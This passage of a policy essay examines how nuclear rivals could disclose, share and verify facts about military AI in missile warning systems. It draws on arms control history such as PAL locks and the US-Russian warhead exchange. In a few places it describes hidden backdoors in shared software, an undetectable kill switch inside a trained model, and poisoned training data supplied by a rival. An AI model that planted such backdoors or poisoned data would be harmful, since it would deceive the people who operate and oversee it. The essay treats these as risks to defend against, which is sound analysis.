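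Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear powers identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. It makes sense to have that conversation before disclosing anything sensitive. If a rival is mainly afraid of automated launch, telling it the error rates of a radar program will reveal sensitive information without reassuring it.

### Doctrine and ruled-out uses

A statement of doctrine can explain what a government uses AI for and who decides on a launch. CNAS warns that a government whose behaviour plainly contradicts its stated principles loses credibility and may weaken those principles for everyone else.

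Shoker and colleagues suggest that states disclose which officials must approve worrying uses of AI, or just define which uses need their approval. A rival would learn that someone is responsible, but not how any software works. Shoker and colleagues think the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre's working group drafted, has made some progress on this.

States can give more definite assurances by ruling out particular uses of AI. CNAS considers two pledges for nuclear powers, one to keep every launch decision under human control and another to put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other reusable craft. The second pledge would not cover missiles. Su and colleagues think a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every autonomous craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because a government could otherwise evade the ban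 by calling a nuclear-capable drone conventional.

Such pledges can have a drawback. CNAS points out that a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might feel safer with automatic retaliation, because it would have less need to launch on an ambiguous warning. If it gave up the automatic system, it might become quicker to fire.

CNAS expects most states to sign a pledge of human control only if they already follow it, so they would lose little if a rival cheated. But a state with a secret automatic system could sign too, and its rivals would have trouble finding out. Signing is therefore weak evidence of human control by itself, although the pledge gives officials in each government something to cite when they argue against automation.

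### Testing standards

Governments may rush AI into service because they think their rivals are doing the same. Publishing their testing procedures might ease that pressure. CNAS compares this to the American military's legal reviews of new weapons. The United States encourages other countries to hold strict reviews, but it does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. Technical experts in the exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran also thought states could be open about standards without revealing sensitive methods.

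The main drawback, as some players in that exercise saw, is that better testing could give a rival better weapons. CNAS leaves each government to weigh the danger of an enemy's AI working reliably against the danger of it failing. That judgement should depend on what the AI does. Both countries are safer if a rival's warning software raises fewer false alarms, as long as the rival does not respond by adopting launch on warning, but only the rival gains if its targeting software gets better at finding hidden missiles.

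Testing methods that help a rival prevent false alarms could also improve its weapons software. CNAS suggests that a government could share how its testing bureaucracy works and keep the technical methods to itself. That gives less help to the rival's weapons programme, but also less to its engineers who are trying to prevent false alarms.

### Deployments and the autonomous incidents agreement

Notice of an exercise or deployment is most useful when the rival will see the activity anyway and might misread it. CNAS builds on this idea by proposing an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for drones and other autonomous military systems that meet a rival's forces, especially in the air and at sea. Governments could also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult each other about incidents, perhaps over a hotline.

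Horowitz returned to the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which describes it as a forum for sharing information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning. The forum could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea.

The best-known model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but CNAS also cites maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of contact with their governments, and prize law set out which ships they could attack and how to keep the crews safe. An autonomous vessel that has lost its communications link presents a similar problem, because nobody can recall it or update it when the political situation changes.

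Rivals can check whether a drone follows rules of behaviour by watching what it does, even though they cannot see its code. Suppose every navy announces that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. Other navies can observe whether the ships keep to this, and if they all do, no autonomous ship will start a battle. But rules tend to fail when states gain by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

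CNAS also considers marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals that show how much they do without human control. But a navy could use false markings, and a marking that a rival trusts but misunderstands could be more dangerous than none. Governments could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of some areas. Such an agreement would help most in disputed waters, but it would be hardest to reach there because each government might think that staying away weakened its territorial claim.

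Su and colleagues want rules of conduct for provocative uses of AI, based on the 1972 agreement and a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. One such use they cite is an Australian, British and American test of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. The rules could be especially valuable if they stopped one country from appearing to hunt another's nuclear forces.

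Past agreements give only modest grounds for optimism. CNAS notes that air and naval incidents between the United States and China continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. An autonomous incidents agreement could prevent a clash between drones from starting a crisis. It would do little about warning software in a command bunker, because a rival cannot observe that software operating, so other measures would have to deal with false missile warnings.

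### Incidents, test results and technical details

Shoker and colleagues suggest a database of international security incidents that foundation models have caused. Public databases of AI failures already exist, but in 2023 they relied mainly on journalism. The workshop left several questions open, including which behaviour counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and privacy.

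Other industries deal with some of these problems by removing names from reports or sending them through a trusted third party. Removing names would not work between two rivals, since each would know that any report it did not write came from the other. A larger group of states could offer some anonymity, though the details of a fault might still identify the country that reported it.

An honest report may also fail to reassure a rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that a government whose AI has caused a serious accident may be unable to explain it convincingly or guarantee that it will not happen again. The government can at least report what it did next, such as switching the software off and returning to an older system.

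A rival would learn more from test results. AI companies publish some of theirs in system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. Shoker and colleagues argue that a card can show what a model can do without revealing the research details needed to copy it. They suggest that cards for military models also cover the risk that people rely on the system too much.

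Outsiders often cannot check a system card, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. The card may also describe a different version from the one in use. Shoker and colleagues note that companies' cards often describe a model before the final training that makes it safer for the public. Similarly, if a military kept updating its software, an accurate card could soon be out of date.

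A state can disclose the average false-alarm rate of its warning system without helping an attacker much. If it breaks that rate down by weather, sensor and type of missile, an attacker could use the figures to choose when to strike and which missiles to use.

Fujimoto and Benz propose the most sensitive disclosures. They want governments to agree on which parts of a military AI system inspectors may examine, which could include the code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers the model learned in training). They acknowledge the objection that this could expose weaknesses to an adversary. They also write that methods for explaining how such models work are not mature enough to provide evidence that all AI experts would accept. A government could therefore disclose this information and still fail to convince its rival.

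Some disclosures may also be illegal. Shoker and colleagues point out that American arms export rules restrict sharing information about certain technologies with foreigners, even when the purpose is to make AI safer. Officials need to check such rules before they promise to disclose anything.

### Four ways cooperation can backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks for a government that cooperates with a rival on AI safety research:

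- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other important technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, could require detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It could give the rival an opening to cause harm, such as a chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

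They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
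| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, are the best things to share because they mostly record what all the parties already know and don't require giving a rival access to an AI system. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and who should receive which information. The remaining danger is mostly political, since governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have done this with telecommunications standards, but they consider such misuse the exception.

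Verification methods check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Checking a claim seldom improves the system, and the parties can agree in advance to check only certain facts. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited observation flights to approved sensors with a set resolution. However, inspectors in a data centre might notice its security arrangements, and a rival that helped design a verification tool could add a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the tool's code and paying people to find flaws in it.

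Evaluations, which measure what an AI system can do and how safe it is, are riskier to share because testers often look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques. When researchers told language models to "think step by step", the models did much better on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Tests of dangerous abilities can also require secret expertise and give a rival a score to aim for.

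Infrastructure includes shared computers and software tools. A rival could use them for its own weapons research or tamper with them.

In the Berkeley workshop's proceedings, Shoker and colleagues describe safety and performance as separate research pursuits, which would allow rivals to cooperate on safety while protecting their work on performance. Bucknall and colleagues see them as harder to separate, because some safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, also make models perform better. Their view is more convincing for warning software, since a program that distinguishes missiles from harmless rockets more accurately is both safer and more capable.

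The ratings are preliminary judgements about research, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating in each area. A low rating for research on verification methods does not mean it is safe to let a rival use those methods on a working nuclear warning system. Protocols are also safe partly because they reveal little. A rival can learn from a shared testing standard how a government should test its software, but not whether the software passed.

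### An example: a rocket that looks like a missile

Suppose that Country A's warning software sometimes mistakes one of Country B's space rockets for a ballistic missile. Country B launches this rocket ten times a year, and the software gets it wrong one time in five, so A can expect two false alarms a year. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Country A could ask B to announce the launches in advance. If B gave notice of nine launches in ten, and the notices reached the officers watching the screens, A would average one unexplained false alarm every five years.

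B does not need to know about the fault to send these notices. But if A asks only about one rocket, B may guess the reason. A could avoid this by proposing that both countries announce all their space launches and missile tests. A might then add a general explanation so that B understands why the notices must arrive on time.

| Subject | What A could tell B | What A should withhold |
|---|---|---|
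| The fault | Its software has mistaken some space launches for missiles | Which rocket, how often and in what conditions |
| The safeguard | Officers check the sensor data themselves, if this is true | Which sensors they use and how long the check takes |
| The repair | Engineers are working on it and, later, that the new version has passed its tests | How the new version tells rockets from missiles |
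| The request | It wants the time, place and direction of each launch, and a contact who can answer questions | Which of these details its software most needs |

Details of the repair are at least as sensitive as details of the fault. If B learned that the new software dismisses any launch with a certain brightness and path, it could try to build a missile that matched both. It could also announce a space launch and fire a missile instead. A's officers should therefore treat a launch notice as one piece of evidence and keep tracking the rocket.

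As a final check, A can assess a planned disclosure against the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe. A general statement about the fault would hardly advance AI anywhere. It might prompt B to look for the same fault in its own software, which would make A safer too. It would expose few secrets if A kept to the middle column of the table.

A less obvious risk is that B could offer its own launch records to help A retrain the software, but alter them so that the software learns to ignore a certain kind of missile. A should therefore train the software only on data it has collected or checked itself.

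If state A's warning software labelled a type of missile as a space launch, telling its rival, state B, would show B how to disguise an attack. A should keep the fault secret, repair it as quickly as possible and have officers examine every apparent space launch in the meantime. Any agreement between the two states to report faults in their warning software should therefore cover false alarms but not missed missiles.

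## Sharing safety methods without exposing weapons

A government that fears an accident in a rival's forces can also help the rival prevent one. People who suggest this for AI usually cite nuclear weapons as the precedent. In the early 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know how it was locking its warheads, and in the 1990s American and Russian weapons designers worked together on warhead safety. But the United States refused to share such methods with China and Pakistan. The reasons for these decisions suggest which AI safety methods rivals could share, and how.

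### Locks, sensors and know-how

The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. In the early 1960s the United States began using permissive action links (PALs), locks that require two codes to be entered at about the same time, so nobody can arm a weapon alone.

An environmental sensing device blocks arming until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a launch. It protects mainly against accidents, since a fall from a lorry, for example, does not reproduce those conditions.

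The basic idea of each device can be stated in one sentence. A competent engineer can use that sentence to design a version for another country's weapons, but will learn almost nothing from it about American warheads.

Advanced warhead locks are much harder to share. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains that designers consider safety, security and control from the earliest design phase. They build the best locks deep into the warhead so that a thief cannot simply bypass them. An American engineer would need to know how a rival's warhead works to advise on where to put such a lock, and the advice could reveal how American warheads work or how to defeat their locks.

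Much of the skill is also tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. In 1995 an American official asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, what worried him most about maintaining Russia's weapons without nuclear tests. He answered, "People." He explained that engineers would make small changes over the years, and that those who had never designed and tested a weapon would not recognise the risks. The exchange appears in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), a collection of participants' memories. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997.

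### Four American decisions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Country and period | Methods at issue | Contact between weapons specialists | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Some, under tight restrictions | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
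| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular and extensive | Shared |

Jeffrey Ding argues that a government can share a simple method by describing it, even to an enemy. A complex method requires tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work together to share it. They will collaborate on something as secret as a warhead only if they trust each other, and regular technical contact builds that trust.

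The United States had only just adopted permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, when it shared the idea with the Soviet Union. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) sets out a crash programme to fit PALs to American nuclear weapons in Europe. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He could do this without showing Soviet engineers an American weapon.

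Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might steal one. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan guard its weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. American officials also debated sharing PALs but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology inside their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable them.

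### How Americans and Russians came to discuss warheads

In November 1991, before the Soviet Union had formally ended, Russia asked the United States for help with nuclear weapon safety and security. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* recounts that Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, made the request in Washington. Russia was about to move unprecedented numbers of warheads out of the other Soviet republics and dismantle them.

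Some of the scientists already knew each other from 1988, when the two countries jointly measured the size of a nuclear explosion at each country's test site. Evgeny Avrorin, a Russian weapons scientist, recalls in Hecker's collection that his side feared the measuring cables would also pick up signals containing secrets. At first the Soviet scientists could not explain the problem without giving something away. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Avrorin considers the trust built by these tests their most important result.

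In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos said that some cooperation on taking warheads apart might help. The US government was slow to reply, so the American laboratories began with less sensitive subjects, such as accident-resistant containers and hazardous materials. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and had met several hundred Russian specialists. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, both sides saw the early workshops as an interim measure while their governments worked towards a formal agreement. The governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994.

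Rodion Voznyuk, another Russian weapons scientist, remembers that the workshops also reassured Russian security officials that scientists could talk without breaking any rules. The working group on storing and transporting warheads, which had the least sensitive subject, made progress more easily and delivered railway cars and emergency equipment to Russia. The specialists did not hold a workshop on taking warheads apart safely until June 2000, seven and a half years after the Russians raised the subject.

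One simple American contribution to that work was a solvent. Both countries had glued high explosive directly to the nuclear core of some warheads, which made them dangerous to dismantle. American scientists had found that dimethyl sulfoxide, which people also use for arthritis, dissolved the explosive. They had heard that the Russians had the same problem, so they presented a paper on the solvent at a joint meeting. The next morning the Russians told them, "This is indeed a gift" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023). The Americans could have explained the chemistry in a letter, since it required no tacit knowledge. But without years of contact they might not have learned that the Russians needed it, and the Russians might not have trusted the answer.

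The two sides also found a way to compare equipment without either depending on the other's. Russian institutes developed a system for monitoring a warhead inside its container, and Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, developed a similar one. Each side then tested the other's system, and the tests confirmed that both worked and did much the same job. The Russian defence ministry later used some of the Russian technology at its own sites.

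This work took a lot of contact and money. A separate American programme to secure warheads for the Russian defence ministry held teleconferences every two weeks, and its budget grew from $3 million for the first project to more than $50 million a year, according to the Stanley Center (2023). Russia's financial crisis made even small contracts attractive to its scientists, so rivals in a stronger position may be less willing to cooperate.

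By 2003 funding for the warhead exchange was shrinking, the governments allowed fewer topics, and disputes over legal liability made contracts harder to approve. Eventually only annual meetings remained. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* quotes two American participants who regret that no new generation of experts is forming relationships like theirs.

### US-China laboratory cooperation

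Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists to a friendship between two physicists, Ray Nix and Yang Fujia, who worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix went on to Los Alamos, and Yang to Fudan University in Shanghai. In 1978 Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese scientific delegation. He had little-known ties to China's nuclear weapons programme, and he spent the next 16 years arranging visits between its scientists and Los Alamos.

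In the early 1980s Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew was the site's first Western visitor. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

By 1994 the Los Alamos scientists had concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked a basic protection against a nuclear explosion if an accident set off the high explosive at one point. Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in weapons safety, and Hecker recommended it as one of four areas for cooperation.

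The State Department approved a programme in July 1994 but limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The programme later expanded to include civilian laboratories in both countries, and the American weapons scientists lost the close ties they had built with their Chinese counterparts.

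The programme held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear materials at an institute in Beijing, but the programme never covered warhead safety.

In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secret designs for American warheads. News reports pointed to Los Alamos, and the cooperation collapsed. An official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, but had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts separately. Hecker, who promoted the programme and so is not a neutral witness, writes that nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. But the panel's findings support his view that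 the theft did not by itself make the contacts a mistake.

Both countries had reason to suspect that scientific visits were used to gather intelligence. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis, and Hecker believes the Chinese knew it.

An attempt to restart the programme failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a letter. In 2004 the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research asked the US government to state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials were willing to write "legal" but not "beneficial". The general would not give way, partly because the Cox report had humiliated China's weapons scientists. Even the scientists' own families seemed to believe that their achievements were stolen.

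Cooperation continued with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials, and China later opened a large training centre for nuclear security. Hecker writes in one passage that this work greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but in another that he is not sure how much of it reached China's weapons complex. The second statement is safer to rely on, because the Americans had lost direct contact with the complex.

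Today there is even less official contact. Strategic competition has derailed it, according to the non-profit NTI (2026). In July 2026, NTI co-hosted a Track 2 dialogue (talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments) on nuclear security near Beijing.

### Trust, politics or proliferation

Two other explanations compete with Jeffrey Ding's. Leaders may refuse to help a rival because opponents at home would attack them for it, or because help could encourage more countries to build nuclear weapons.

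Political risk is a good explanation for the Chinese case. American and Chinese scientists had known each other for years by 1994, and the Chinese wanted to talk about warhead safety, but the US government did not allow it. The Soviet case is harder to explain this way, because relations were terrible in 1962. But a speech about the principle of a lock gave the Soviet Union no equipment, so it may have carried little political risk.

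The proliferation explanation fits Pakistan well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping a "non-nuclear-weapon state" to acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan counts as one because it first tested a weapon after 1967. The explanation fits China less well, because China tested a bomb in 1964 and so counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The legal reason Agnew heard in Washington was therefore weak, although officials could reasonably worry that China would pass on what it learned.

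Jeffrey Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the three cases that involved complex methods, technical trust and political relations rose and fell together, so the cases cannot show which mattered more. Hecker's account suggests that each depends on the other. Political leaders decide whether specialists may meet often enough to build trust, and specialists who trust each other can make a political decision easier. In the Russian case, the scientists worked out much of what the warhead exchange should contain before the governments negotiated, and the governments then needed only three short rounds to agree on it.

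Equality between the two sides may also have mattered. Olga Vorontsova, a Russian participant, says the early contacts assured her institute that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. Ryabev thought that if only one side benefited, the other would become suspicious. By contrast, China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China had far more to learn.

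Americans who spend years in regular contact with a rival, teaching it how to think about safety, may also teach it how to run a better weapons laboratory. Advocates of building trust tend to understate this risk. Hecker believes Chinese visitors were less interested in specific American secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and did research. China later rebuilt its main weapons institute along American lines, with its own graduate school to preserve tacit knowledge. Hecker still thinks the cooperation was right, and argues that China would have built a strong programme anyway.

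### What the equivalent would be for AI

The closest equivalent to a permissive action link (PAL) would be a barrier that stops software from sending a launch order unless two people enter codes. The equivalent of an environmental sensing device would be a check that stops warning software from reporting an attack unless conditions match those in which engineers have tested it. A simple version might only check that every sensor is switched on. An advanced version would have to recognise when incoming data are unlike the software's training data, which is much harder.

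The table rates six methods by the features that mattered for nuclear weapons. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Method | How easy is it to convey? | How deeply is it built in? | Does it also improve performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers check the sensor data before anyone acts on an AI warning | Easy: it is a written rule | Not at all | Slightly |
| No electronic connection between AI and launch systems | Easy | Only in the wiring around the software | No |
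| Labels on AI-written material in briefings | Easy | Slightly | Slightly |
| Return to older software when the AI becomes unreliable | Easy if a sensor has failed, hard if the data are unfamiliar | Moderately to deeply | Yes |
| Simulated attacks and false alarms for testing | Hard: the designers must know how real sensors behave | Deeply | Yes |
| Tools that trace why a model raised an alarm | Hard: researchers are still developing them | Deeply: they need the model's internal values | Yes |

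A government could share the first three methods as McNaughton did, in a speech or a published manual. This would reveal little, and the rival would not have to trust anyone. It might not add much, because the rival's engineers have probably thought of the methods already. But an engineer who wants such a rule could point to a rival that has adopted it when trying to persuade sceptical superiors.

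The last two methods are more like the advanced locks. Good test data for a missile warning system would reveal what its sensors can and cannot see. Much of the skill in testing AI is knowing where a model is likely to fail, which people learn by working with many models. Specialists would have to meet regularly to share that skill, and Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of help riskier than shared protocols.

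Specialists could reduce the risk by working together on a system that neither military uses. For example, they might build software that finds forest fires in public satellite images and study the errors that smoke, clouds and sunlight cause. Each team could take home what it learned about testing without describing its own warning system. American and Russian scientists did something similar when they worked together on basic physics that was useful for weapons but did not involve warhead design.

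Rivals could also share their analysis of dangers and leave each side to find its own solutions. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts in this way from 2014 until the pandemic stopped the meetings in 2020. They discussed how terrorists might attack and what a security system would need to do, but mostly not the technology itself, which largely avoided American worries about technology transfer. The organisers assumed that China could build whatever it needed. It can do so in AI too, since Chinese companies already make the best downloadable models.

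Pakistan's fear of a kill switch would be even harder to overcome with AI, because nobody can reliably inspect a trained model for a hidden instruction the way an engineer can take a lock apart. A military should therefore not accept a rival's finished software for its warning system, but it can accept a description of a method and write its own version. The two militaries could then test each other's versions on harmless data, as the Americans and Russians did with their warhead monitors.

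Engineers can copy code exactly, so a file can carry some know-how that the designers of a mechanical nuclear lock would have had to teach in person. However, militaries may retrain or replace their AI models every few months, and advice about an old model may not apply to the new one. Sharing complex methods would therefore require contact for as long as the software keeps changing, but the American exchanges with both Russia and China broke down within about ten years.

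### When safer systems lead to riskier deployment

PALs also show how a safety device can make a dangerous deployment more acceptable. President Kennedy was so worried about American nuclear weapons in allied countries that he stopped sending more to Europe. The halt lasted until plans to install PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive. The locks made it harder for an ally to seize a weapon or for a disturbed soldier to fire one, but they also removed an objection to deploying the weapons more widely.

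Help with warhead safety could have had a similar effect in China or Pakistan. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles because it fears an accident might put them together once it had better locks. It could then launch them faster in a crisis, and its rivals would have more reason to fear a sudden attack.

A military that does not trust AI might likewise install it in its warning system once a rival has shown how to catch most of the errors. In the formal model described earlier, such riskier use can outweigh a modest safety gain.

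Safety methods that make the software more accurate are the most likely to encourage a military to use it for more tasks. A rule that two officers must check the sensor data is less likely to do so, because it adds work and takes time. But even a simple safeguard could persuade cautious officers to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

The danger is smaller if the rival has already deployed the system. The United States had nuclear weapons in Europe before it had PALs, and adding these locks made those weapons safer regardless of what happened to later shipments. A government should find out whether a rival already uses AI in its warning system before offering to improve it. If the rival already uses AI, better testing can prevent false alarms. If it does not, a simple rule or barrier is the safer offer, and the government should hold back help that would make the software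 good enough to install.

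## Checking a rival's statements without exposing secrets

A government that asks whether its rival uses AI for missile warning may get an honest answer and have no way to confirm it. The same is true of the usual assurance that a human makes the decisions about nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot show how many AI programs a state has or what engineers have connected them to.

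### Why "a human decides" is hard to check

Armed drones are the simplest example. The same aircraft can attack on an operator's command or let its computer choose the target, and only the control software differs. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would consider inspecting that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards. The owner might not even need new software, because autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon, according to another article on the security website Lawfare.

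Nuclear warning software is harder still to check, because it runs in a bunker where a rival never sees it operate. The same code for recognising missile launches could show its results to an analyst or feed them straight into a system that sends launch orders.

The claim of human control is also vague. Su and colleagues note that some governments may take it to mean a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, and others a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, found a similar ambiguity in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive relied on a human operator to "select" targets, but left unclear whether an operator who says "Go" when the computer offers only one target has selected it. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's report of an attack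 could satisfy the same wording. Rivals therefore need to agree on which visible act counts as a human decision before either can check for it.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Governments seldom allow inspections, the obvious way to check a rival's statements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible even though both states would be better off with one.

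In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other could respond by attacking or arming too. Instead, they can agree that the first state will not arm and the second will offer it better terms. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps its side of the deal without inspections if:

[λ + (1 − λ) · τ] · S ≥ λ · G − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is what success would bring, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The cheating state loses S if its new weapons appear or if the other state detects the effort first, which happens with probability τ.

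Suppose a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, would bring 60 units if it succeeded and takes 1 unit to attempt, for an expected gain of 5. If the deal leaves 20 units to reward compliance, it holds as long as the other state would detect cheating at least 17% of the time. Inspections could raise the detection rate, but the inspecting state could also learn from them where to strike. The more that state could gain by attacking, the more it will want from the deal, and the less remains to reward compliance.

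| What inspections add to the value of attacking | Reward left for compliance | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17% |
| 5 | 15 | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 44% |
| 15 | 5 | 100% |

With these invented numbers, inspections that add more than 15 cannot work, however good they are at catching cheats.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had nothing left to hide, but its obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weakness. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could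 count in the shipyards. Most US-Soviet agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

The model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never leads to a false accusation. Checks on software could easily lead to one. For example, if an officer approves a report within seconds, an inspector might wrongly conclude that nobody read it. This risk would give a government with honest procedures another reason to refuse monitoring.

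### Where AI falls on two scales

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might learn.

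Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 weapon technologies by how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. Long-range rockets since 1970 are easy to distinguish and have few uses, and several agreements have covered them. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make fuel or bomb material, but it is isolated enough for governments to tolerate intrusive inspections. Warships and military aircraft are easy to recognise, but the underlying technology is widely used, so agreements have relied on intelligence or limited inspections. Cyber weapons and modern drones are both hard to distinguish and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and the only agreement they found there, the ban on biological weapons, has no means of verification.

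A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Civilian spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

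Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. Their data support this forecast only indirectly, because they left out technologies that merely support weapons, such as communications. Warning and decision-support software would belong to that group. The table gives rough judgements for three uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Can a rival tell permitted from forbidden uses? | How widely is it built in? |
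|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Hardly: the same program could advise an analyst or trigger a launch order | Moderately: it serves a few specialised centres, though their sensors may also support conventional forces |
| Decision support | Hardly: the same model could summarise fuel supplies or nuclear options | Very widely: headquarters, intelligence agencies and companies can all use similar models |
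| Large training centres | Partly: the building is easy to see, but not what its computers are doing | Widely in the civilian economy, much less in nuclear forces |

Decision support fits the dead zone best. Early warning looks more like nuclear technology, which suggests that restricted inspections might be possible. But integration measures how many secrets an inspector might come across, not how serious each one is. A visit to a single warning centre would reveal little about tanks or ships, yet it could show an attacker how to stop the country from detecting an attack.

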